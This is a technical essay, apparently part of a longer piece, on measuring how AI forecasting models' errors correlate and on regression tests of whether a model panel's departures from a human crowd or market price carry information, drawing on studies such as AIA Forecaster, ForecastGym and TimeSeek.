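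Time to resolution and topic are measures of difficulty that require no forecasts. A question that closes tomorrow is usually easier than one that closes in six months, though tomorrow's vote in an evenly divided parliament may be a toss-up. Topic is an even cruder measure, because every topic includes both near-certain questions and close calls.

| Measure of difficulty | Main advantage | How it can mislead |
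|---|---|---|
| Other AI models' errors | Precise when many models answered | Absorbs any bias that AI models share |
| ForecastBench's adjustment | Compares entrants that answered different questions | Absorbs any bias that the entrants share |
| Human crowd's forecast | Comes from outside the panel and before the outcome | Hides errors that people and models share |
| Time to resolution | Known in advance, needs no forecasters | Leaves much of the difficulty uncontrolled |
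| Topic | Known in advance, needs no forecasters | Comparing only within topics hides a bias that affects a whole topic |

Spiro offers an unintended example of selecting questions by the panel's own performance. To deal with leakage, he repeated his analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were correct with more than 95% confidence. The raw error correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. But the Metaculus community's Brier score rose from 0.084 on all 568 questions to 0.100 on the remaining 414, so it was only about 0.04 on the questions he removed. Those questions were much easier than average for people too, so the filter removed easy questions whether or not it caught leaked ones.

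### How a shared bias passes for difficulty

Suppose half the questions ask whether a government project will meet its official deadline. All the models in a panel trust official deadlines too much, and each is wrong on 50% of these questions. Human forecasters don't make this mistake and are wrong on 10% of them. On the other half of the questions, models and humans are both wrong 10% of the time. Within each kind of question, the models' errors are independent.

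With the same failure rates as before, two models are both wrong on 13% of the questions. If an analyst measures difficulty by the panel's own errors, the deadline questions are hard and the others easy. The expected rate of joint failure is then 13%, which matches the observed rate, so the models seem to share nothing beyond difficulty. But if the analyst uses human errors instead, all the questions are equally hard, and the expected rate under independence is 9%. The extra four percentage points show that the models fail together for a reason that doesn't affect people.

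The first analyst has mistaken the panel's bias for question difficulty. Adding more models with the same bias wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. This method would also hide shared insight, because if every model had found some evidence that humans had missed, the panel's small errors would make those questions look easy.

The most extreme way to hold difficulty fixed is to subtract the panel's mean forecast on each question and correlate what remains. The deviations of N models from their mean always add up to zero, so if all the models vary equally around it, the average correlation between pairs must be −1/(N − 1), or −0.25 for a panel of five, however much the models have in common. A researcher who forgets this could mistake the negative correlation for evidence of diversity.

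ForecastBench's adjustment also misses errors that all entrants make. This doesn't harm its leaderboard, because shared errors don't change how entrants rank against each other, but they do affect whether anyone should trust the entrants.

Small panels cause a further problem even without any shared bias. Suppose every question has a true failure rate θ of 0.3, and an analyst estimates it from the share of five other models that were wrong. This share varies by chance, so its square averages 0.132 instead of 0.09. The analyst could mistake this noise for differences in difficulty and miss a real excess of joint failures. Counting pairs of different models corrects this. If m of n models are wrong, m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) estimates θ² without overestimating it on average.

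Human forecasts are a better measure of difficulty for detecting panel-wide bias, but they aren't neutral. If the humans could read the local newspaper and the models couldn't, the models' joint failures would reflect missing information and not a misreading of the evidence. If the humans trusted official deadlines like the models did, their errors would hide the bias just as the panel's do.

It therefore helps to run the analysis twice, measuring difficulty once by the other models' errors and once by human forecasts. If two models still fail together more often than the other models' errors predict, they share something the others lack, such as a developer or a data source. If the excess appears only when human forecasts are used to measure difficulty, it is common to the whole panel.

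### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers who compare models on multiple-choice tests usually correct for chance agreement instead of estimating difficulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four answer choices per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, pairs matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

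More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after the study accounted for shared developers and similar sizes. Better models may be growing more alike, but question difficulty could also explain the agreement. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on harder questions, which may contain one especially tempting wrong answer. The comparison with random choice can't separate these explanations because it treats all wrong answers as equally tempting.

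Correcting for chance doesn't make this measure usable on yes/no questions, where every pair scores 100%. With k choices, the chance rate is 1/(k − 1), which is also 100% when k = 2, so the corrected value is (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), or 0/0.

CAPA, the accuracy-adjusted measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, works on yes/no questions but doesn't control for difficulty. If two models share nothing and answer the same easy and hard questions as before, each is right 70% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. But they agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. Difficulty alone therefore produces a chance-corrected value of (0.66 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.19 for right-or-wrong answers.

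Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with tempting wrong answers more carefully. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmark families and collected five answers from each model to each question. For every pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question tend to converge. The expected rate for a pair with error rates p₁ and p₂ is

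(p₁p₂)/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h

where h is the probability that two wrong answers from the other models match, averaged over questions. This is a leave-pair-out baseline, since the pair under test doesn't contribute to h. If one wrong option attracts nearly everyone, h is high and the pair's agreement counts for less.

Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write differently also fail differently. They measured how much two models' writing differed by how little one model's ordinary text helped a compression program shorten the other's. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs whose text differed more had less correlated failures on all ten benchmark families, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Even among the 20% of pairs whose text differed most, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.086, so the models still shared more failures than the baseline predicted.

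The leave-pair-out baseline can't reveal a bias that all 38 models share. If every model favors the same false answer, h rises and the baseline counts their agreement as expected. This is acceptable for the paper's question, which is how pairs of models compare with one another. But a value near zero doesn't prove that two models are unbiased.

On yes/no questions, the baseline loses its advantage. Two wrong answers always match, so h is always 1 and the baseline depends only on the models' overall error rates. For our unrelated models with easy and hard questions, the observed rate is 0.13/0.47 ≈ 0.28 and the expected rate is 0.09/0.51 ≈ 0.18. The corrected value is 0.12, even though only question difficulty links the models' errors. A useful version for forecasting would estimate how often models outside the pair fail on each question, rather than which wrong answer they choose.

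### A decomposition with millions of answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked each model the same question hundreds of times, so they could separate the effect of the question from variation between individual answers unusually well. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities with known but hard-to-guess values, rather than forecasting questions. Fifteen models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions before seeing any other model's answers. The study measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of +1.

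It divided each error into the model's overall bias, the model's additional average error on that question, and the remainder specific to that answer. The second part accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance in a model's errors, so a model mostly repeated the same error each time it answered a question.

The remaining errors behaved almost exactly like independent noise. After the authors subtracted the average error for the question and the experimental run, the correlation between two answers from the same model was between −0.010 and +0.032. When they subtracted only the average for the question, the correlation was as high as 0.65 in one model. Its runs had used different versions of the prompt, and answers from the same run shared the prompt's effect.

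Averaging cancels only the noise, so it reduced error only a little. Teams of thirty copies of a model had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy. The reduction would have been an estimated 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. When copies in small teams read each other's answers and then revised their own, the spread within teams fell by 93%, but the question-level error was practically unchanged.

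Independence given the question applies only to repeated answers from one model, which are separate random draws by design. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and their average errors per question had a correlation of 0.83. Part of this correlation arose because all fifteen models pulled their estimates toward about a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This pull makes every model's error depend on the true value, much as the error of a yes/no forecast depends on the outcome. After removing this pull, the correlation was 0.69 by the same method and as low as 0.60 by others.

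The study doesn't establish what causes the remaining correlation. Similar training text, question wording, and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute, although an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer. The study covers only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters and little room to reason. Frontier models may well make fewer repeated errors.

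For forecasting, the decomposition is useful mainly as a warning that holding the question fixed removes more than its difficulty. The question-level part also contains the model's systematic mistakes about the question. If a researcher holds that part fixed and finds that the remaining noise is independent, the shared error is still in the 90% that the researcher set aside.

### How many forecasters is a panel worth?

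Studies often turn a correlation into an effective number of forecasters:

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

The average of N equally variable errors with a correlation of r between each pair varies as much as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent errors. With the Fermi study's median correlation of 0.906, thirty copies of one model are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of those would be equivalent to about 1.7. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/r, and adding more forecasters cannot raise it above that limit.

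For Spiro's three models and his raw error correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.18, which seems to fit his description of them as a single oracle. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3 independent forecasters.

Neither figure is a count of independent views, because all the forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome, which raises the raw error correlation. If three forecasters each toss a coin to choose between 0.3 and 0.7, and half of the questions resolve yes, their raw error correlation is 0.86 and the formula gives 1.1 forecasters. Three calibrated models with separate evidence and Brier scores of 0.16 have a correlation of 0.64, which gives 1.3. So three independent and fairly good forecasters could look almost as redundant as Spiro's models.

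Forecasts of amounts lead to the same misunderstanding. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States between 2020 and 2022. Averaging the models reduced relative error by 34%, barely more than the best single model's 33%. According to the paper, the reduction would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. But when a new wave of infections surprises everyone, every model's forecast is too low, even if the models share no data or methods. A 97% reduction is therefore an unrealistic target, and the gap between 34% and 97% doesn't measure how alike the models are.

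The within-outcome correlation controls for the outcome but not for question difficulty. The invented models described earlier, whose forecasts averaged 0.8 on obvious yeses and 0.4 on surprising ones, have a within-outcome correlation of 0.8, so three of them are worth 1.15 independent forecasters. With difficulty held fixed, their correlation is zero and they are worth three. Both numbers are correct. The first reflects that averaging would do little to even out the models' forecasts across the yeses, and the second that their random deviations are unrelated. An effective number of forecasters means little unless the study states which correlation it used.

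## Testing the panel's shared departure from the crowd

Correlations among evaluators can be the same whether the panel shares good evidence or a bad habit. The two cases differ in whether the panel's common view improves on the human crowd's forecast. We can test this by checking whether the shared departure, the panel's mean forecast minus the crowd's, predicts the crowd's errors.

For each resolved question, c is the crowd's forecast, m is the panel's mean forecast and y is the outcome. The test fits a straight line through all the questions by least squares:

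y − c = a + b(m − c)

The left side is the outcome minus the crowd's forecast. A positive b means that the crowd was more often too low where the panel was higher and too high where the panel was lower.

When the intercept a is fixed at zero, the slope b is also the weight on the panel that gives a mix of the two forecasts the lowest Brier score. A mix with weight w on the panel is c + w(m − c), so its error is (y − c) − w(m − c). Least squares minimizes the average square of this error, which is the Brier score. If b is 0.25, the best mix on those questions is a quarter panel and three quarters crowd.

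### Three possible results

Suppose the crowd gives a probability of 0.30 on each of 200 questions and the panel gives 0.50, a shared departure of +0.20. The weight on that departure depends on how many of the questions resolve yes.

| Share resolving yes | Weight b on the panel | Crowd's Brier score | Panel's Brier score | Best mix's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.14/0.20 = 0.7 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.246 |
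| 0.30 | 0/0.20 = 0 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| 0.24 | −0.06/0.20 = −0.3 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.182 |

With a weight of 0.7, the panel was right to go higher than the crowd but went too far, and the best forecast was 0.44. With a weight of zero, the panel's departure carried no information, so anyone who had the crowd's forecast should have ignored the panel. With a weight of −0.3, the panel moved the wrong way, and the best forecast was below the crowd's, at 0.24. The standard error of the weight is about 0.16 with 200 unrelated questions, so an estimate of −0.3 is only weak evidence that the true weight is negative.

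These weights assume that a is zero, because a can't be estimated from the example. When every departure is +0.20, a line with a = 0.14 and b = 0 fits the first row as well as one with a = 0 and b = 0.7. The intercept a captures a constant error in the crowd's forecasts, which doesn't depend on which questions the panel singled out.

Questions with different departures can separate the two. Suppose the crowd and the panel both give 0.30 on another 200 questions. If 30% of these resolve yes, the crowd was too low only where the panel's forecast was higher, so a is zero and b is 0.7. If 44% of these also resolve yes, the crowd was too low everywhere, so a is 0.14 and b is zero, and adding 14 points to every crowd forecast would have worked better than using the panel's forecasts.

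### Working out the weight from published scores

Few studies report b, but some report enough to calculate it. If B_c and B_m are the Brier scores of the crowd and the panel, D is the average squared departure and a is zero, then

b = ½ + (B_c − B_m)/(2D)

In the bottom row of the table, this gives 0.5 + (0.186 − 0.250)/0.08 = −0.3. The best mix has a Brier score b² × D lower than the crowd's.

A panel as accurate as the crowd gets a weight of one half, and a more accurate panel gets a larger weight. A less accurate panel still gets a positive weight if its Brier score is worse by less than D. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored significantly worse than the market price. Copying the price would have been better than submitting those forecasts, but their departures from it could still have carried useful information.

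### What pushes the weight down, and what pushes it up

Even an unbiased panel will usually have a weight b below 1, because noise makes its departures larger than its information justifies. Suppose the informative part of the departure has a standard deviation of 0.10, and each model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. For a single model, b is the informative variance divided by the total variance, or 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. Averaging five models cuts the noise variance to 0.008 and raises b to 0.56. But if all five models share the same noise, averaging removes none of it and b stays at 0.2.

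Errors in the crowd's forecast raise b, since c appears on both sides of the equation. A prediction market's price can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the event. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasts of the 2024 American presidential election. Donald Trump's average chance of winning was 59.5% on the prediction market Polymarket, 2.4 points higher than on its rival Kalshi over the same weeks. One trader with several accounts had reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. A panel at 58% would have been below one market and above the other, and would have got some credit for any noise in either price that it didn't share.

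If the crowd is overconfident, the regression can give a positive weight even to a panel that has no information about the questions. Suppose the crowd forecasts 0.90 on half of the questions and 0.10 on the rest, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second resolve yes. A panel that always answers 0.50 departs from the crowd by −0.40 on the first group and +0.40 on the second, and the outcomes differ from the crowd's forecasts by −0.10 and +0.10 on average. The regression therefore gives b = 0.25.

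This could happen with real models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models tend to hedge toward 50%, answering perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. The solution is to give the crowd's forecast its own coefficient, as in y = a + g × c + b × m. The regression then compares questions on which the crowd gave the same forecast. If the panel's answers scatter at random around 0.50, b will be near zero.

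### Shared and individual departures

One model may know something that the rest of the panel doesn't. To test this separately, we can add that model's deviation from the panel mean:

y − c = a + b(m − c) + d(pᵢ − m)

Here pᵢ is the forecast of model i. Suppose the crowd gives 0.30 and the panel 0.50, as before, and one model gives 0.60 on half the questions and 0.40 on the other half. If 44% of each half resolve yes, d is zero and the model's disagreements with its peers don't help predict the outcome. If 49% of the first half and 39% of the second resolve yes, d is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, so the final forecast should include half of each disagreement.

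The panel's consensus adds information to the crowd's forecast if b is positive and adds nothing if b is zero. The same rule applies to d and the dissenting model's forecast.

Testing each model alone against the crowd mixes the shared departure with the model's individual deviation. Suppose the shared departure accounts for three quarters of the variance in a model's departures from the crowd and has a weight of 0.8, while the individual deviation is uncorrelated with it and has a weight of zero. A regression on pᵢ − c alone would give the model a weight of 0.6. Five such regressions could look like five separate confirmations, though all would reflect the same shared information. The models' individual deviations sum to zero on each question, so a single regression must leave out at least one of them.

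### The log-odds version

The straight-line regression counts a departure from 2% to 6% as only four points, even though the odds have tripled. A logistic regression can measure departures in log-odds instead. With L(p) for the log-odds of a probability p, the log-odds that a question resolves yes are

L(c) + a + b(L(m) − L(c))

where L(m) is the average of the models' log-odds. A computer finds the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. On the 200 questions above, with a again fixed at zero, the weights become 0.72, 0 and −0.36, close to the earlier ones because 0.30 and 0.50 are both far from the extremes. For rare events the two versions can differ a lot, and a single confident mistake, such as a forecast of 0.1% for something that happens, can dominate the log-odds version.

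Forcing the weights on crowd and panel to add up to 1 is also too restrictive. If both forecast 0.8, a mix with weights b and 1 − b always gives 0.8. But as with the two calibrated models earlier, two 0.8 forecasts based on separate evidence can justify about 0.94. Giving L(c) and L(m) separate coefficients allows this, and in this example each coefficient would be 1.

### An older test from economics

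Economists have long used regressions like these to compare forecasts of output and inflation. One forecast "encompasses" another if the second adds nothing useful to it. In *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (1990), Ray Fair and Robert Shiller regressed the actual growth of American output on the growth two models had predicted, with a separate coefficient for each. The less accurate model could still have a coefficient clearly above zero, which meant that its forecasts contained information the other's lacked.

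David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold's *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (1998) starts from a regression of one forecast's error on the difference between the two forecasts' errors. If the first forecast is the crowd's, its error is y − c and the difference is (y − c) − (y − m) = m − c. The regression is then the shared-departure regression with a = 0, and the crowd encompasses the panel when b is zero.

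Harvey and his colleagues found that the ordinary significance test rejects encompassing too often when large errors are common, and they proposed more robust alternatives. Yes/no questions raise a related problem, because an outcome with a 50% chance has a variance of 0.25 and one with a 5% chance has a variance of less than 0.05. The standard errors have to allow for this difference and for the fact that forecasts on the same question share one outcome.

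### A weaker forecaster that improved on the market

The best-known positive result comes from the AIA Forecaster, a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several agents search the news and forecast separately. A supervisor agent then runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and a last step moves the combined forecast away from 50% to correct for hedging. The panel's agents are normally all copies of one model, OpenAI's o3.

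Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 heavily traded prediction markets about politics, economics and technology that had resolved in April and May 2025. It forecast each market as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But when they used a regression to find the best mix of the system's and the market's forecasts, the system's weight was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and the mix scored 0.106.

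By the formulas above, these scores imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. Moving a third of the way from the price to the system's forecast would have improved accuracy, but moving all the way would have overshot.

Alur and colleagues don't say whether they kept the five forecasts on each market together when they resampled the data. If they treated those forecasts as independent, the interval is too narrow. The interval for the market's weight is given as 0.53 to 0.80, but it should mirror the interval for the system's weight and end at 0.88, so one of the numbers is presumably a misprint. The method also allowed only weights between 0 and 1, so it couldn't have shown that the system's departures from the market pointed the wrong way. Any leaked outcomes would also look like insight in this test.

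On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system had a weight of 0.87 and a Brier score of 0.075, compared with the market's 0.097. This test is less useful because 0.075 matches the score of a version that had seen the market price, while the system scored 0.085 without the price. A forecaster that has already mixed the price into its answer should get most of the weight, because mixing it in again should add little.

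### A real panel with nothing to add

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) came closer to testing a real panel's shared departure from the crowd in *ForecastGym*. Every two days, they saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. After 144 of the questions had settled, they removed any mention of the market price from one service's saved results and gave those results to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They then mixed the models' mean forecast with the price.

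Every mix they tried scored slightly worse than the price alone. They didn't estimate the best weight, but their scores imply that it is roughly −0.1 for the last forecast on each question and roughly zero over all dates. Rounding in the published scores could move either figure by almost 0.1.

| Test | Market alone | AI alone | Mix | Weight on the AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, liquid markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
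| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench markets | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| Tao and colleagues, last forecast | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.179 (one fifth AI) | about −0.1 (implied) |
| Tao and colleagues, all dates | 0.199 | 0.224 | 0.200 (one fifth AI) | about 0 (implied) |

Both kinds of departure occurred among the questions. Before Norway's central bank made its September interest rate decision, all four models lowered their forecasts of an increase because their notes repeatedly emphasized softer inflation. The market's forecast rose, and the bank raised rates. Another question was whether a title's average review score would be above 90. A day after the title's release, scores above 90 appeared, and the models' forecasts jumped while the market was still below 50%. The question resolved yes. Across all the questions, such insights didn't outweigh the mistakes and noise.

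The AIA Forecaster may have helped when this panel didn't because its agents could choose their own searches, while the ForecastGym models had to use saved search results. An AI judge that knew the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the panel's worst shortfalls to missing public information as to misreading. Alur and colleagues also left out sports questions, while sports and culture together made up 109 of ForecastGym's 150 questions. With only one study on each side, we can't tell which difference mattered most.

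### When departures are worth following

A single weight can hide large differences between kinds of questions. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the prices. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score 17% lower than the market's just after opening and 83% higher just before closing. Because it beat the market just after opening, its best weight at that point must have been above one half.

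Claude differed from the market by more than 20 points on 303 forecasts. It won 80.9% of these disagreements on markets priced between 40% and 60%, but only 19.8% on markets priced below 10% or above 90%, where its Brier score was 72% higher than the market's.

The second result may show that Claude's disagreements with the market contained some information, even though it lost most of them. A forecast that differs from a price of 95% by more than 20 points must be closer to the middle. If the price is right and a win means that the outcome fell on Claude's side of it, Claude should win about 5% of the time at that price, and no more than 10% on any market in this group. Winning 19.8% would then mean that, where Claude disagreed, upsets were at least twice as common as the prices implied. Claude's forecasts moved much too far from the price, but a small move in the same direction might have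 improved on it. There were only 81 such cases, though, some of them from the same market on different dates, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

Hedging could explain part of this pattern. A model that shifts its forecasts toward 50% departs furthest from the most extreme prices and doesn't depart at all from a price of 50%. Its large departures in markets priced near 50% must therefore have another cause, possibly real evidence.

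### Systems that see the crowd's forecast first

Some systems on ForecastBench combine their own forecasts with the crowd's. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes an entry from the company Cassi that first forecasts with o3 and GPT-5. On market questions, it then compares its forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. This "crowd-adjusted" entry had a Brier score nearly 0.01 better than the same system without the adjustment.

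The improvement shows that the price contained information that Cassi's forecast lacked. Testing whether Cassi's forecast also contained information that the price lacked requires comparing the two. *The copier line* makes this comparison for a Cassi entry from May 2026 and finds that the entry's Brier score was 0.022 better than the price's, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters' median was 0.017 better.

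Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the testing of 527 forecasters. According to the post, these two forecasters don't need the correction because other people had named them in advance as likely to be the best. That argument is reasonable, and it makes Cassi's entry the best evidence on ForecastBench that an AI system can add information to a market price.

Models that see the market price don't always give their own forecasts the right weight. When Tao and colleagues showed the market's quotes to Gemini 3.8 Flash and let it trade, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. On the same questions, the best weight for the four-model panel's disagreement with the market was about zero. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets on which words will come up in company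 earnings calls. It prompts a model to start from the market's probability and revise it using text, and reports better calibration than with ordinary prompts.

Trading profits offer another rough test, because betting on the side of each departure makes money before costs if the departures are in the right direction. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models traded on Kalshi for 34 days early in 2026 and all lost money, 13.8% on average. FutureSearch, a company that bets where its AI disagrees with the market, has done better. Its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio grew by 6% between June and September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But profits also depend on fees and the size of each bet, and newspapers are more likely to write about the winners.

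### Errors that people and models share

None of these tests can detect an error that the crowd and the panel share, because that error cancels out of m − c.

Suppose the crowd and the panel both believe officials too readily. On half of the questions, officials say a project is on schedule, and the crowd and the panel both give it a 60% chance of finishing on time. On the other half, officials admit to trouble, and both give 20%. In each half, 40% of the projects actually finish on time. The crowd's errors of +20 and −20 points average out, so the intercept is zero. The panel never departs from the crowd, so b can't be estimated. Comparing Brier scores doesn't reveal the shared bias either, because the crowd and the panel both score 0.28.

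A shared error can also make small departures from the crowd look very important. If the crowd gives 60%, the panel 55% and the true frequency is 40%, then the weight b is −0.20/−0.05 = 4. The panel seems to have extraordinary insight, even though its error is three quarters as large as the crowd's. If the panel had given 65%, b would be −4. A weight far outside the range from 0 to 1 is therefore a reason to look for an error that both forecasts share.

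In his third study, Spiro compared the average signed errors of the three models with those of the Metaculus community on five topics. He separated the questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from those that resolved later.

| Topic | Models' average error, in points | Crowd's average error before ChatGPT | Crowd's average error after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16 questions) | −8.1 (8 questions) |
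| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31 questions) | +2.7 (15 questions) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34 questions) | +16.8 (6 questions) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20 questions) | +1.7 (11 questions) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90 questions) | −6.5 (19 questions) |

Before ChatGPT, models and people both overstated the chance of yes on technology questions by about 25 points, so the average departure between them would have been close to zero. The correlation of 0.87 reported earlier (p = 0.053) is based on only five pairs of errors, taken from the first two columns. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

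The correlation is poor evidence for that, though it may well be true. Without technology, which had only 16 earlier questions, the correlation falls to about 0.55. The models and the crowd were also forecasting the same events, so if fewer technology questions than usual happened to resolve yes, both would seem to have overestimated. With 16 questions and the community's overall accuracy, chance alone would typically shift the crowd's average error by about seven points, and the models' average would tend to shift with it.

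For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for AI overconfidence, but he acknowledges the change could be noise. A permutation test found no significant difference between the two periods (p = 0.92).

### Has the crowd started to follow the models?

People who consult AI models could also pass the models' errors on to the crowd, which would make the crowd a worse baseline every year. In his second study, Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. He measured how far the community forecast moved between the last one before November 2022 and the first one after the start of February 2023.

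The community tended to move toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.007). But good forecasters all move toward the truth as news comes in, so Spiro regressed the movement on both the gap between the earlier community forecast and the eventual outcome and the gap between that community forecast and the models' forecast. The outcome gap had a clearly significant coefficient of 0.061. The model gap had a coefficient of 0.023 (p = 0.36), so a 10-point gap between the models and the community went with a movement of about a quarter of a point.

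Spiro's claim that movement toward the truth fully explains the shift is too strong. The 95% interval for the models' coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073, and the study had little chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. The models in the regression were also newer than the version of ChatGPT that forecasters could have used in early 2023. So the study found no sign that AI had influenced the community, but it couldn't have ruled out a modest influence. It also has little bearing on today's crowds, because many more people now use these models.

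### Adding a second baseline

A forecast that comes from neither people's judgment nor a model's can expose some of the errors they share. The historical base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, is the obvious choice. With h for the base rate, the regression becomes

y − c = a + b(m − c) + g(h − c)

In the example of the official announcements, h is 0.40 on every question, so h − c is −0.20 where officials were confident and +0.20 where they weren't. The outcomes differed from the crowd's forecasts by exactly these amounts, so g is 1. The crowd and the panel should both have ignored the officials and used the base rate. If the panel had departed from the crowd on some questions, b would show whether those departures contained any information beyond the crowd's forecast and the historical record.

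Forecasting systems already use both kinds of baseline, though on different questions. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its market questions from forecasting platforms and automatically generates its dataset questions from sources such as Yahoo! Finance. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) receives the market price for market questions and a historical base rate for dataset questions. To detect an error that the crowd and the panel share, a researcher would need both baselines on the same questions.

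The analyst has to choose the base rate carefully, before anyone looks at the outcomes. For the Tarrow Bridge, it could be the share of all closed bridges that reopen on time or the share of its own deadlines that the ministry meets, and these could be very different. With enough candidates, an analyst can find one that makes the crowd look biased. For an event without close precedents, such as the first use of a new law, there may be no sensible base rate.

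Base rates can also share the error. If the ministry has a long record of missed deadlines but recently replaced an unreliable contractor, its historical rate of meeting deadlines will be too low. People and models who know that record may be too pessimistic for the same reason.

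## Testing whether closer agreement makes the consensus more likely to be right

The tests so far treat every panel forecast of 90% alike, whether the five models' forecasts ranged from 88% to 92% or from 70% to 97%. Most people would trust the panel with the narrower range more. They might believe only that forecasts turn out right more often when the models agree, or they might believe the stronger claim that a 90% consensus (the panel's average forecast) deserves more trust when the models agree closely. The weaker claim can easily be true when the stronger one is false.

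Suppose a panel's consensus is 5% on 100 questions and 50% on another 100, and it is perfectly calibrated at both levels. The models agree closely on most of the 5% questions, but their forecasts vary widely on most of the 50% questions. A forecast counts as right if it gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast counts as right half the time.

| Consensus | Models agree closely | Models scatter |
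|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 of 80 right (95%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| 50% | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| All questions | 86 of 100 right (86%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

Every row except the bottom one has the same success rate in both columns, so anyone who already knows the consensus learns nothing from the spread about whether it is right. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would instead conclude that agreement is a strong sign of correctness.

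### Why confident panels look united

Measuring spread in percentage points produces this pattern almost automatically. If models typically fall 0.5 above or below the consensus in log-odds, their forecasts run from about 38% to 62% around a consensus of 50%, but only from about 3% to 8% around a consensus of 5%. Measuring spread in log-odds removes this distortion, but not necessarily the whole pattern, because models may really agree more about near-certain events.

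Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, had language models answer the same forecasting question several times and measured uncertainty by the variance of the answers. Their test set had 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Brier scores tended to be worse where the answers varied more, although the relationship weakened among the most variable answers. But the comparison doesn't control for the forecast probability. A calibrated forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 at 5% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same pattern would appear if answers merely varied more when the forecast was near 50%.

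Dai and colleagues also used outcomes and human forecasts to train a small model that turns a single forecast into a distribution of possible probabilities. The variance of this distribution tracked errors more consistently. But the distribution is built from Beta distributions, and a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean p has a variance of p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). If α + β were the same for every question, the variance would be proportional to p(1 − p), the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast. It would then rank questions by expected error without adding any information beyond p. The trained model mixes five Beta distributions, and its variance may add some information, but a plot of errors against variance can't show whether it does.

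A model's own confidence rating raises the same problem. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the average Brier score fell from 0.620 for the forecasts with the lowest relative confidence to 0.423 for those with the highest. Models may simply have reported higher confidence for matches with a heavy favorite, and their probabilities already reflected how heavily a team was favored.

### The interaction test

To find out whether agreement adds anything, we can let the weight on the consensus depend on how closely the models agree. In a logistic regression, the log-odds that a question resolves yes are then

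a + g × L(c) + b × L(m) + k × A × L(m)

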